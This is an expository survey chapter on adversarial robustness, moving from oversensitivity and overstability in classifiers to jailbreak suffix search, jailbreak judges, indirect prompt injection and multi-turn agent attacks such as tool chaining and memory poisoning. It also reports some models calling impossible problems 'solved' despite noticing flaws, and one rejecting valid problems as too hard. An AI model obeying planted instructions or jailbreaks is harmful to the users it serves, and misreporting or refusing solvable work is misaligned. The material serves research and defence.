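Most of the attacks described so far succeed when a model changes an answer it should have kept, which Jia and Liang call oversensitivity. Their term for the opposite failure, in which a model keeps an answer it should have changed, is overstability. The table shows both for an imaginary voice assistant that controls a lamp.

| | Response stays the same | Response changes |
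|---|---|---|
| Meaning stays the same | Correct: "Turn on the lamp" and "Switch on the lamp" both turn it on | Oversensitivity: "Turn on the lamp" turns it on, but "Turn the lamp on" plays music |
| Meaning changes | Overstability: "Turn on the lamp" and "Don't turn on the lamp" both turn it on | Correct: "Turn on the lamp" turns it on, and "Turn off the lamp" turns it off |

"Meaning" here includes only what affects the correct response. "Turn on the lamp I bought in Leeds" contains new information, but the assistant should still turn on the lamp.

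A norm budget can express only oversensitivity. Under the image definition, an attack succeeds if f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The correct label of x + δ doesn't appear, because the budget is supposed to keep it fixed. No attack of this kind can succeed against a model that gives every input the same label. To find overstability, a researcher has to know that the right answer has changed:

f(x\*) = f(x), but O(x\*) ≠ O(x)

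Here x\* is the altered input and O gives the correct label, which in practice comes from people. Tramèr and colleagues add a norm budget to this definition too. Without one, an attacker could take any 3 that the model misclassifies as an 8 and call it an altered version of some ordinary 8.

### Which two inputs to compare

Jia and Liang illustrate overstability with the sentences "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881". They mean different things, but a reading system may treat them as the same. Jia and Liang say that their distractor attack exploits this weakness. But the attack makes the system change its output when the right answer hasn't changed, and this behavior is labeled oversensitivity in the table above.

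Suppose the question is "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" and the passage gives the answer as Prague. The attacker adds the Tadakatsu sentence, and the system answers "Chicago". The name of the failure depends on which inputs one compares:

| Inputs compared | What should happen | What the system does | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The passage with and without the Tadakatsu sentence | The answer stays "Prague" | Changes its answer | Oversensitivity |
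| The Tadakatsu sentence and the same sentence about Tesla in 1880 | Only the one about Tesla counts as an answer | Treats both as answers | Overstability |

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) pointed out that the same ambiguity exists for images. If people read a picture as a 3 and a classifier labels it an 8, the classifier looks oversensitive when the picture is compared with an ordinary 3, and overstable when it is compared with an ordinary 8. Almost any error can be described either way unless there is a limit on how far apart the two inputs may be.

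Jia and Liang's claim that distractors work because the system fails to detect a changed name or date still makes sense. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* supports it with an analysis of 1,000 distractors, using estimates of how much each word of a question contributed to a model's answer. When the distractor left out a noun or adjective that the model relied on, the attack failed 63% of the time, compared with 40% for the other distractors. For a question about the Count of Melfi, "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Bracco" did not fool the model, but "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Melfi" did.

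The explanation fits AddCommon less well. That attack searches for common words that mislead the model and doesn't try to imitate the question, so there is usually no near-copy of the question for the model to mistake for a match.

### Dialogue edits that should and should not matter

Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, tested the same systems for both failures. Their main task used a million conversations in which people help each other with the Ubuntu operating system. The dialogue system reads a conversation and writes the next reply. One F1 score, from 0 to 100, compares the technical verbs in that reply, such as "install", with those in the reply a person wrote, and a second compares the technical nouns.

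"Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models" tested five "Should-Not-Change" edits, which should leave the reply the same, and two "Should-Change" edits, which should alter it. The table shows verb scores for VHRED, a recurrent network, which scored 5.94 with ordinary training and unedited conversations.

| Edit | Example | Ordinary training, edited text | Trained on the edit, edited text | Trained on the edit, unedited text |
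|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Should not change the reply* | | | | |
| Swap neighbouring words | "want you to go" → "want to you go" | 6.10 | 6.47 | 6.42 |
| Drop common words | "ate the carrot" → "ate carrot" | 5.49 | 6.23 | 6.29 |
| Paraphrase from a database | "bought a bike" → "purchased a bicycle" | 5.38 | 6.39 | 6.32 |
| Paraphrase with a neural network | "How old are you" → "What's your age" | 4.25 | 5.89 | 6.11 |
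| Add grammar errors | "decent hardware" → "descent hardwares" | 5.60 | 5.93 | 6.05 |
| All five | – | – | – | 6.74 |
| *Should change the reply* | | | | |
| Add a negation | "I want some coffee" → "I don't want some coffee" | 6.06 | 5.01 | 6.07 |
| Use an antonym | "install Ubuntu" → "uninstall Ubuntu" | 5.85 | 5.43 | 5.98 |

For the first five edits, a score below 5.94 indicates oversensitivity. The neural paraphrases lowered the score most, but people rated their quality at only 3.26 out of 5, so some of that drop may come from lost content. Swapping words did not lower VHRED's score, but it did lower the scores of a second system, trained with reinforcement learning.

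A system that responds to an added negation or antonym should score lower, because the score still compares its reply with a person's reply to the original conversation. Neither edit significantly changed either system's scores.

To reduce oversensitivity, Niu and Bansal continued training on edited conversations paired with the original replies. This mostly helped on unedited conversations too, especially when they combined all five edits. People who compared 100 pairs of replies preferred the system with combined training in 49% and the original system in 28%. The combined training left out negations and antonyms, so the result doesn't show whether one system can learn to avoid both failures.

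Overstability needed a different method, because the data contained no correct replies to the altered conversations. Pairing them with the old replies would have taught the system to ignore the word "not". Niu and Bansal instead used a max-margin loss, which penalises the system if the old reply t is nearly as probable after the altered conversation a as after the original s. With the signs arranged so that training minimises the total, the loss for one example is

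−log P(t | s) + max(0, 0.1 + log P(t | a) − log P(t | s))

The first term is the ordinary training loss. If the reply's log-probability is −20 after the original conversation and −20.04 after the altered one, the second term is 0.06. This term reaches zero once the old reply is about 10.5% more probable after the original conversation than after the altered one, since e^0.1 ≈ 1.105. A fully trained system already met this condition for replies written by people, so Niu and Bansal used the system's own replies as t.

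This training lowered VHRED's score on negated conversations from 6.06 to 5.01 without hurting it on unedited ones. A lower score shows that the reply moved away from the old one, but not that it got better. In one conversation, someone suggests reinstalling a program called grub. Before the training, VHRED replied that it wanted to install Ubuntu, whether the advice was to reinstall grub or not to. Afterwards, it replied to the negated advice by saying twice in one sentence that it didn't know how to do that.

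A second task produced a more extreme case of overstability. Two copies of a program called DynoNet each held a private list and exchanged messages to find the one entry they shared. They normally succeeded 94% of the time. When Niu and Bansal replaced every word in the messages with a random one, except for names that might appear in the lists, the success rate was 95%. When they randomised those names too, it was still 82%, because the programs could also guess entries directly.

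### Keeping the answer when the question is gone

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, deleted words instead of changing them. Their method, input reduction, scores each word by how much the model's confidence in its answer y falls without it:

importance of word i = f(y | x) − f(y | x without word i)

The method repeatedly removes the least important word and rescores the rest, as long as the model's answer stays the same. To save time, it estimates the scores from a gradient, much as HotFlip does. It reduced the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to the single word "did". The model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 78% to 91%.

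Questions from SQuAD, the reading comprehension dataset that Jia and Liang attacked, shrank to an average of 2.3 words. People scored an F1 of 80.6 on the full questions but only 31.7 on the reduced ones.

The reduced question "did" has no right answer, so it is not strictly a case of overstability; the model's mistake is to remain confident. The intermediate reductions can come closer to the definition. The method removed "Broncos" first from "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", although the passage named different practice grounds for the Broncos and the Panthers. A model that doesn't need the team's name to answer may well give the same answer about the other team.

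Feng and colleagues then retrained the models to be uncertain about reduced inputs by maximising the entropy of the output, which is highest when all answers are equally probable. The reduced SQuAD questions grew to an average of 5.0 words, and accuracy on full questions did not fall. The question about Tesla was now reduced only to "spend Astor money on?".

Question-answering models also ignore important words in complete sentences. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* examined a model that answers questions about pictures. When asked how symmetrical the white bricks on a building were, the model correctly answered "very". It gave the same answer when asked how spherical the bricks were, or how fast the bricks were speaking. Replacing the subject of a question with an unrelated noun, such as "tweet", left the answer unchanged for 75.6% of the questions the model had originally got right.

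The model also kept more than half its accuracy when the researchers deleted every word except "color" from all the questions. But it kept 44% even with empty questions, so many of its correct answers evidently came from the picture and from knowing which answers are common.

The same model was also oversensitive. Putting "in not a lot of words" before each question cut its accuracy from 61.1% to 35.5%. Its reliance on generic words explains both this drop and why replacing a noun often made no difference.

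Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, use "undersensitivity" for what Jia and Liang call overstability. They avoided the problem with nonsensical inputs by using SQuAD 2.0, a later version in which the system must respond "no answer" to questions the passage doesn't answer. An altered question can then have a definite correct response.

Their attack replaces names in the question with other names of the same type, and succeeds only if the model gives the same answer with a higher probability. BERT assigned a probability of 98% to "San Mateo" as the new name of Fort Caroline after a Spanish attack. When "Robert Oppenheimer" replaced "Fort Caroline" in the question, the probability of that answer rose to 99%.

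With its largest search, the attack succeeded on 54.7% of the questions that BERT tried to answer. Welbl and colleagues inspected 100 successful attacks and judged 84 valid, meaning that the altered question made sense and needed a different response. This suggests a true success rate of about 46%. Replacing other kinds of words succeeded on up to 95% of questions, but only 51 of 100 examples were valid.

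The best defence was to add questions with randomly replaced names to the training data and label them "no answer". This cut the attack's success rate from 54.7% to 18.9% and left the overall F1 at 76.5. But F1 on answerable questions fell from 77.1 to 72.2, while F1 on unanswerable ones rose from 76.0 to 80.7. The defence partly replaced one failure with the other, because BERT now rejected more answerable questions.

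The same training raised BERT's F1 under AddSent, Jia and Liang's main distractor attack, from 66.0 to 70.3, even though it used no distractors. Welbl and colleagues list distractors among the edits that preserve meaning, which would make a model's failure on them oversensitivity. But their result supports Jia and Liang's explanation, overstability, because training a model to notice changed names also made it harder to distract.

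*DuReader_robust* (2020), a Chinese reading test, has a separate set of questions for each failure. Its baseline systems came close to human performance on ordinary questions. Their scores fell more on the overstability questions than on the oversensitivity ones.

### How training on small perturbations can backfire

Jacobsen and colleagues showed how much of an image a classifier can ignore. They built a network that can run backwards, from its final layer to a picture. The final layer contains one number for each class, which are used to choose the label, and many other numbers that don't affect it. They combined the class numbers from one photograph with the unused numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 ImageNet classes as the first.

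One explanation for overstability is that the usual training loss rewards a network for finding enough evidence to choose the right label, but not for using all of it. A gradient-based attack produced similar failures in an ordinary network.

Training a classifier to withstand small perturbations can make it more overstable, according to Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. Tramèr and colleagues explain why:

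1. Take an image x, and let ε\* be the size of the smallest change that would make people give it a different label.
2. Norms don't match human judgement, so some changes larger than ε\* leave the label as it was. For example, one change with an ℓ2 norm of 19 turns a goldfinch into a pineapple, while random noise of the same size leaves it a goldfinch.
3. If training makes the model keep its label only for changes smaller than ε\*, a larger harmless change may still fool it. The model is then oversensitive.
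4. If training uses a budget large enough to cover those harmless changes, the model must also keep its label for the change that turned x into something else. It is then overstable.

A distance that matched human judgement would avoid this dilemma, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task. With such a distance, anyone could label an image correctly by finding the nearest labelled example.

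They tested the argument on MNIST digits that they had altered until people read a different digit. With changes of up to ε = 0.3, an undefended network classified 33% of these images as people did. The network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist changes of this size did so for none. The test set was small, but the pattern was the same for other norms and defences, and even training against changes smaller than 0.1 made networks more overstable than undefended ones.

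Another defence was proven to label at least 87% of test images correctly under any change of up to 0.4. It agreed with people on only 12% of 50 images that one of the researchers had altered by hand within that limit. The proof was based on the original labels, even where people would label the altered image differently.

Such networks can score well on ordinary tests because MNIST is so uniform. For instance, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit in this collection is an 8, and remains one after changes of 0.4, but it isn't what makes a digit an 8. Slightly rotating and shifting the training images reduced the problem, but networks trained with large budgets still did worse than undefended ones.

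### Both failures in current language models

Rewording a problem without changing its meaning still affects language models. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) examined advanced maths problems that models had solved in their original form but failed when the wording changed. The models then tried again, with and without the beginning of an expert's solution. When only one of the two attempts succeeded, it was the one with the expert's beginning 90 times and the one without it 28 times. Giving models the beginning of their own earlier solution, adapted to the new wording, had no clear benefit. Wording may therefore not have been the only obstacle, and some of the original successes may have come from luck or memory.

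*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tests for both failures with famous probability puzzles. Many models did worse when a puzzle was disguised but kept its structure, especially models running without step-by-step reasoning. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens a losing one, and the contestant should switch to the remaining door. The paper also tests a version in which the contestant should not switch, which a model will get wrong if it relies on the resemblance to the original.

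Language models sometimes return to an old answer after working out the new one. *ReverseMath* (2026) inverts maths problems to make a different quantity the unknown. In one case, a model correctly calculated −1, rejected it because it was negative, and changed its working to reach 20, the answer to the original problem. This happened less often with newer test problems, which models are less likely to have seen in training. In *MatheMagic* (2025), models had to learn altered rules of arithmetic from examples. Even Qwen2.5 32B, the larger model discussed in the paper, gave the ordinary answer more often than chance would explain.

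Input reduction also has a recent counterpart in *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025), which removed the question itself from maths problems. Some models still answered correctly, with the same reasoning as before. The paper suggests that they may have memorised similar problems. But a reader can often guess what a school maths problem will ask, so a correct answer doesn't prove memorisation.

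Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved*, measured how often models register a false premise. They wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each with a valid version and a version made impossible by changing one value or assumption. The models had to end each reply with the status "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt didn't warn them that a problem might be flawed. Rejections of valid problems need to be counted too, because a model could otherwise do well by rejecting everything. One open model, gpt-oss-120b, rejected 10 impossible problems but also 14 valid ones, always on the grounds that the calculation was too hard.

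GPT-6-Astra, GPT-5.6-Sol and Opus 5.5 each rejected all 30 impossible problems, while the older Opus 4.8 rejected seven and Sonnet 5 rejected three. Models that solved more valid problems did not always reject more impossible ones. On a separate set of 25 valid problems, Opus 4.8 solved 19 and GPT-5.5 solved 16, but GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the impossible problems.

In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but cannot pull it down. The loads should lift the beam's left end by 3.49 mm, but in the impossible version a gauge shows it has moved down. Haiku 4.5 based its calculation on the gauge reading. Sonnet 5 took the reading as proof that the end had stayed down. Fable 5.1 wrote that the reading contradicted the rest of the problem, then ignored the reading and reported the problem as solved.

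Whether Fable 5.1 was overstable depends on what counts as its output. Its explanation changed with the premise but its status did not, so software that reads only the status would miss the contradiction. This was the usual pattern among three recent models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, which together failed to reject 12 of 90 impossible problems. They mentioned the flaw in all 12 replies and solved a corrected version of the problem in 11.

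Yang and Wang later retested four models from one provider, replacing "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking the models to explain the defect. Three of the models rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three also solved fewer valid ones.

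## From altered inputs to jailbreak prompts

HotFlip uses a gradient estimate to pick the most damaging character to swap, and the same estimate can guide attacks on models that write text. Researchers first used it to find phrases that mislead a model on almost any input. They later used it to find jailbreaks, which are inputs that make chat models answer requests their developers had trained them to refuse.

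### Phrases that work on any input

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for one short phrase that causes a chosen error when attached to any text in a dataset:

minimise, over phrases p, the average of L(ỹ, f(p; t)) over texts t

Here p; t is the phrase followed by the text, ỹ is the output the attacker wants, and L is the model's loss for that output. Finding the phrase requires access to a model's gradients, but anyone can then use it without that access.

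The attack is limited by the length of the added phrase. Longer phrases work better but are easier to notice. A classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews fell from about 86% to 46% with one added word, 29% with three and 13% with ten. Wallace and colleagues excluded words that express an opinion from the phrases, since adding "amazing" to a negative review would make it partly positive.

In textual entailment, adding one word before the hypothesis cut accuracy from about 90% to below 2% on pairs where the hypothesis follows from the premise. Two of the five best words were negations, which could arguably change the right answer, but the other three did almost as much damage. The effective words were mostly associated with contradictions in the training data, so the models had learned to use that association as a shortcut.

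For reading comprehension, the phrase contained a false answer, and the attack succeeded only if the model gave exactly that answer. The attack succeeded against BiDAF on 32% of "why" questions and 44% to 48% of "who", "when" and "where" questions. When Wallace and colleagues cut every question down to its question word, the rate rose to between 96% and 100%. BiDAF evidently chose answers that fitted the type of question, which is also why it could answer questions with most of their words missing.

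The last target was GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI that continues whatever text it receives. A six-token phrase made it write racist text. A continuation has no correct label, so the researchers read 100 samples. They judged 98% to be offensive or about race and 63% to contain an explicitly racist statement, so the success rate depended on which criterion they used. They also found that the search for a phrase worked about as well without users' texts, so it no longer needed an original input.

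### Automated suffix search

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar search to chat models. The attack leaves the user's request unchanged and adds a 20-token suffix. Because harm is hard to express as a loss, the search instead maximizes the probability that the model starts its reply by agreeing.

An attack succeeded in one test if the model output a particular harmful string exactly, and in the other if the model made a reasonable attempt to comply with a harmful request. A person sometimes had to judge whether the model had made such an attempt.

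| Model | Exact string | Request, with a suffix made for it | New requests, with one shared suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 88% | 99% | 98% |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 57% | 56% | 84% |

On Llama 2, a suffix optimised over 25 requests worked better on new requests than a suffix optimised for a single request did on the request it was optimised for.

The suffixes also transferred to commercial models. On 388 requests, the best single suffix succeeded 47.4% of the time with GPT-3.5 and 34.5% with GPT-4, but only 1.8% with Claude 2. Counting a request as answered if any of several suffixes worked raised the rates to 86.6%, 46.9% and 2.1%. Vicuna, one of the models used to compute the suffixes, was trained on ChatGPT's replies, and Zou and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why the suffixes worked so often on GPT-3.5.

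Three things changed between HotFlip and the suffix search:

| | HotFlip, 2017 | Universal phrases, 2019 | Suffix search, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | Edited | Kept, with a phrase added | Request kept, with a suffix added |
| Budget | 10% of characters | A few tokens, up to about ten | 20 tokens |
| Success | Wrong label on text that people still label correctly | Chosen label or answer, or offensive text | Exact string, or an attempt to comply |

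The 20-token limit mainly keeps comparisons with other search methods fair. It has little to do with concealment, because anyone can see the suffix.

### Why jailbreaks have no norm budget

Zou and colleagues describe the rules for attacking a chat model as "more clear-cut" than those for attacking a text classifier. Someone who alters a film review to fool a classifier has to preserve the reviewer's opinion. In theory, a chat model should not produce harmful content however the prompt is worded, so an attack is still valid if it adds gibberish or rewrites the whole prompt. Zou and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers had less success against chat models partly because they were used to attacking classifiers, where the main difficulty was keeping the correct label unchanged.

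Concealment also matters less, because the person typing the jailbreak is usually the attacker and already knows what it says.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* why image researchers needed a norm. Replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog changes a classifier's label, but nobody would call this an attack. The norm rules it out by requiring the new picture to stay close to the original. A rule against harmful output applies to every input, so a jailbreak prompt has no original to stay close to.

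Attackers may even alter the model. Someone who wants dangerous information from a language model benefits from retraining it to stop refusing, even if its other abilities suffer, whereas retraining an image classifier to give wrong labels would prove nothing.

Without any limit on the input, it is unclear what should count as an attack. Rando and colleagues point out that a model asked to repeat harmful text may produce harmful output without revealing any new weakness. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that the field has no standard definition of a valid jailbreak.

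Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues define an attack as a function that turns a request the model should refuse into another request with the same intent that the model answers. Under this definition, a jailbreak again has an original input, the plain request, but the attacker may change every word of it. A jailbreak is then a form of oversensitivity, because the model's response changes even though the intent is the same.

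Losing the norm also removed a useful check. If an attack on an image classifier failed even with an unlimited budget, researchers knew the test was faulty, because an attacker could always swap in another image. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) observes that this check doesn't carry over to language models. Automatic attacks on these models had no limit and still often failed where people succeeded, so a failed attack was weak evidence of robustness. With word replacement on film reviews, automatic attacks had done better than people.

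### Who decides that an attack worked

In early jailbreak studies, researchers searched the model's reply for common refusal phrases. If they found none, they counted the attack as a success, even if the reply was harmless or useless. Most researchers now ask another language model to judge the reply.

In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) compared several such judges with human labels. Two of the researchers labelled 2,000 replies without knowing which attack or model had produced them, and counted a jailbreak as successful only if the reply was harmful and relevant to the request.

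| Judge | Agreed with people | Harmless replies called successes | Successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, trained for the HarmBench test set | 92% | 4% | 18% |
| Llama 3 70B, with the researchers' instructions | 91% | 10% | 6% |
| Llama 3 70B, with instructions from JailbreakBench | 84% | 3% | 42% |
| LlamaGuard 7B | 77% | 8% | 52% |

The two middle rows use the same model with different instructions. It would recognise 94 out of 100 successful jailbreaks with one set of instructions and 58 with the other. Two papers could therefore report very different success rates for the same attack on the same model.

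Rando and colleagues add that an attacker can also fool the judge, and that a defence which filters replies the way the judge does may get a nearly perfect score while letting through whatever the judge misses. Automatic checks on the meaning of altered texts had a similar weakness, but they were used only to determine whether an attack was valid, whereas the unreliable judge is used to determine whether a jailbreak worked.

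### A budget based on unusual text

Boreiko and colleagues tried to restore a common limit so that researchers could compare jailbreaks fairly. Their limit measures how unusual the attacker's text is, without reference to any original. They counted pairs of neighbouring tokens in a collection of a trillion tokens from books, websites, code and other sources, and estimated how likely each token is to follow another:

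P(b | a) = number of times b follows a / number of times a appears

They added one to each pair's count so that a pair missing from the collection would not get a probability of zero. The perplexity of a stretch of text is the geometric mean of 1/P over its pairs. If three tokens form two pairs with probabilities of 1/100 and 1/10,000, their perplexity is √(100 × 10,000) = 1,000. Ordinary phrases have much lower perplexity than random strings of tokens.

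The attacker's input must stay below a perplexity of 38,276 in every window of eight tokens. Boreiko and colleagues chose this number so that 99.9% of ordinary text would pass. They also recorded how much computation each attack used, which serves as a second limit. Perplexity is calculated from a table of token-pair counts, which takes little compute to consult and doesn't depend on the model under attack. The table also lacks the weaknesses of a neural network because it isn't one.

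They then adapted five attacks to this limit and ran them with 300 harmful requests on ten open models. The table shows average success rates.

| Attack | What the attacker adds or changes | No limit | Adapted to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | A hand-written template and a searched suffix | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | A searched suffix, as in Zou and colleagues' work | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | Readable text before the request | 22% | 19% |
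| PAIR | The request, which a language model rewrites | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | A suffix designed to read more naturally | 10% | 10% |

The filter stopped nearly all PRS and GCG attacks in their original form, because their suffixes were gibberish. After the researchers changed the searches to avoid rare pairs, these two attacks again had the highest averages, ahead of the attacks designed to produce readable text. An earlier study had reported low success rates for searches under a perplexity filter, which Boreiko and colleagues say created a false sense of security. Defences for image classifiers had often looked strong for the same reason.

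Boreiko and colleagues conclude that searching over tokens beats having a language model write the attack. Most of the evidence comes from PRS, which also uses a human-written template. GCG, which has no template, leads AutoDAN by only five percentage points on average and did worse than AutoDAN on four of the ten models.

The limit is also loose. Under a stricter threshold that only 95% of ordinary text would pass, PRS's success rate on Llama 2 7B reached only about 25%, compared with 63% under the normal limit. But a service with that threshold would turn away many more legitimate users. Even the looser limit rejected 0.3% of the test requests in English, 29% of the same requests in German and 69% in Finnish.

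This budget does only part of what ε did for images. It gives researchers a shared number and describes what an attacker must do to get past one kind of filter. It doesn't ensure that a person would find the text normal, because a sentence can be nonsense even if each pair of neighbouring tokens is common.

### Instructions hidden from the user

Concealment matters again when the attacker and the user are different people. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in emails, web pages or shared documents that an assistant may read. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a report that an attacker wrote, and the report might contain instructions to send the attacker the user's files.

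The attacker now has a reason to hide the planted text, because a user who sees it may stop the assistant, and so may a program that scans documents for instructions. There is also an original input, the document without the planted text, and the assistant should carry out the user's task in the same way with or without that text. In this respect the attack resembles Jia and Liang's distractor sentences, though they had no reason to hide theirs.

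Success can also be easier to measure than for a jailbreak. In an example from Rando and colleagues, the assistant either sends an unauthorised email or doesn't. They still consider the attack unbounded, because the planted text can take almost any form and work over several steps.

### Attacks that take many turns

An agent built on a language model repeatedly calls a tool, such as a search or an email program, reads the result and decides what to do next. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests such agents with 644 malicious tasks in 28 simulated settings. In some attacks a malicious user writes the instructions, while in others an attacker replaces some of the observations the agent receives from its environment.

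The second kind resembles Lin and colleagues' timed attacks on Atari agents, but AgentLAB limits only the number of turns, not the size of each change. The limit is between 5 and 20 turns, depending on the attack. AgentLAB also uses "white-box" in a different sense, to describe an attacker who can read the agent's written reasoning but not its parameters.

The reason for spreading an attack over time also differs. Lin and colleagues looked for the few moments when a wrong move would harm the agent most. The attacks in AgentLAB mostly do it to avoid asking for anything suspicious all at once. One attack, tool chaining, leads the agent through a series of tool calls that each look harmless but together complete the malicious task. Tool chaining is closer to Lin and colleagues' enchanting attack, which also led the agent to a chosen state one action at a time.

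The table shows how often three of the five kinds of attack succeeded.

| Agent's model | Persuading the agent to do the whole task | Tool chaining | Planting a task in what the agent reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 78.1% | 96.3% | 93.1% |
| GPT-4o | 74.0% | 94.1% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 59.8% | 94.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46.2% | 95.9% | 43.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27.2% | 73.3% | 0% |

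Jiang and colleagues report an average of 69.9% for GPT-5.1 across all five attacks, but their own figures average 60.2%. Newer models have since replaced all the models they tested.

To test whether the extra turns helped, they compared the planted tasks with a single planted message that told the agent to put the malicious task first. The single message succeeded 62.5% of the time with GPT-4o and 2.1% with GPT-5.1, compared with 79.9% and 21.5% for the longer attack. The choice of attack made almost no difference on Gemini and none on Claude. The single message was a fixed text, while the longer attack adapted to the agent's behaviour, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra turns.

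Success also rose with the cap on turns, going from zero to about 80% with GPT-4o as the cap on planted messages rose to five. Some of this increase is true by definition, because an attack that succeeds within three turns also succeeds within five. But Jiang and colleagues found that extra turns helped more than extra rounds of improving each message.

Another attack plants false notes about the user's preferences, which the agent stores in its memory and retrieves weeks or tasks later. The attacker first uses a language model to check that each note is inconspicuous enough. On Qwen-3, a detector that scans for planted instructions cut the success rate of planted tasks from 93.1% to 6.9%, but cut the success rate of false notes only from 48.0% to 41.2%.

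*AgentDoG2* (2026) comes closer to the old question of when to attack. It studies covert goal manipulation, in which an attacker redirects an agent from its authorised goal without an obvious jailbreak. The attacker looks for steps on which many later decisions depend. In the paper's test cases, an agent makes 49 tool calls on average, and the change of goal may be noticeable only when someone traces a late action back to an early assumption.

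### Whether jailbreaks are adversarial examples

*Bleeding Pathways* (2025) treats jailbreaks as adversarial examples for chat models. It argues that both exist because training cannot cover all of a model's possible inputs, and that in both cases an attacker can search for the input that makes a chosen output most probable. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) instead distinguishes attacks on vision and speech models, which often rely on imperceptible changes, from attacks on language models, which exploit meaning, grammar and context.

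The earlier attacks all had a correct answer that people could check, and this separates them from jailbreak prompts better than imperceptibility does. People could see the misspelled insults that got past Perspective and hear the noise in CommanderSong, and Jia and Liang's distractors relied on their meaning.

Rando and colleagues accept that jailbreaks belong to the same field but argue that they are harder to define, solve and evaluate. Zou and colleagues consider the rules for jailbreaks more clear-cut. Nicholas Carlini is an author of both papers, and the two claims are compatible. Zou and colleagues are describing the input, where the attacker no longer has to preserve a label. Most of the difficulty that Rando and colleagues describe lies in the output, where someone has to decide what is harmful.

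They also consider the objection that jailbreaks are the easier problem, because a classifier must call some pictures "cat" and others not, while a chat model only has to follow the rule of never explaining how to build a bomb. They answer that this rule is hard to define and test, because people can ask for the same knowledge in many ways, including through a series of innocent questions.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers both altered inputs and jailbreak prompts in one taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). NIST's summary lists evasion, or altering inputs to cause errors, under both predictive and generative AI, and misuse under generative AI only. According to the OECD, the taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge, and covers direct and indirect prompt injection and the security of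 agents. It therefore keeps the older distinctions between kinds of attacker but adds new categories for their goals.

The practical disagreement is over whether researchers should return to artificial problems. Schwinn and colleagues think they should, at least sometimes. One of their proposals is to train a model to reveal a secret key only when it receives a particular hidden input, then test whether an attack can extract the key. Success would be as easy to check as a wrong label, and the researchers would know in advance that a successful input exists. Rando and colleagues also favour narrow, formal problems for scientific work, but say that a vaguer demonstration is worthwhile if it exposes a real danger.

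Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge the main risk, that progress on an artificial problem may not carry over to real ones. Image classifiers trained to resist small perturbations still failed on simple changes of colour. People have also found plain rewordings that jailbreak most leading models and that automatic searches had missed. However, defenders of language models have an advantage that image researchers lacked, because a filter can check both a request and its reply for harmful content. An image classifier outputs only a single label, which gives a filter nothing to inspect.
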